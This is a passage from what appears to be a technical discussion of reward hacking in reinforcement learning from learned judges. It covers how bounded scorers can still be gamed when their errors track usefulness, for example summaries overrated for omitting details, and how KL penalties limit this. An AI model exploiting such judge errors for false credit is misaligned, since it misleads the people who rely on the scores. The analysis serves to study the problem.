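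Most faithfulness scorers and rubric judges have a fixed maximum score, so they don't have the problem of heavy-tailed errors. But the guarantee for light-tailed errors doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that the error is unrelated to usefulness. An entailment model, for example, can overrate a summary because the summary leaves out details that readers want.

A KL penalty also restricts useful changes. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty kept answers from growing too long, but it also held the policy close to the original model and lowered the score GPT-4 gave it. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.01) in all four main runs, so the difference in false credit came from the judge.
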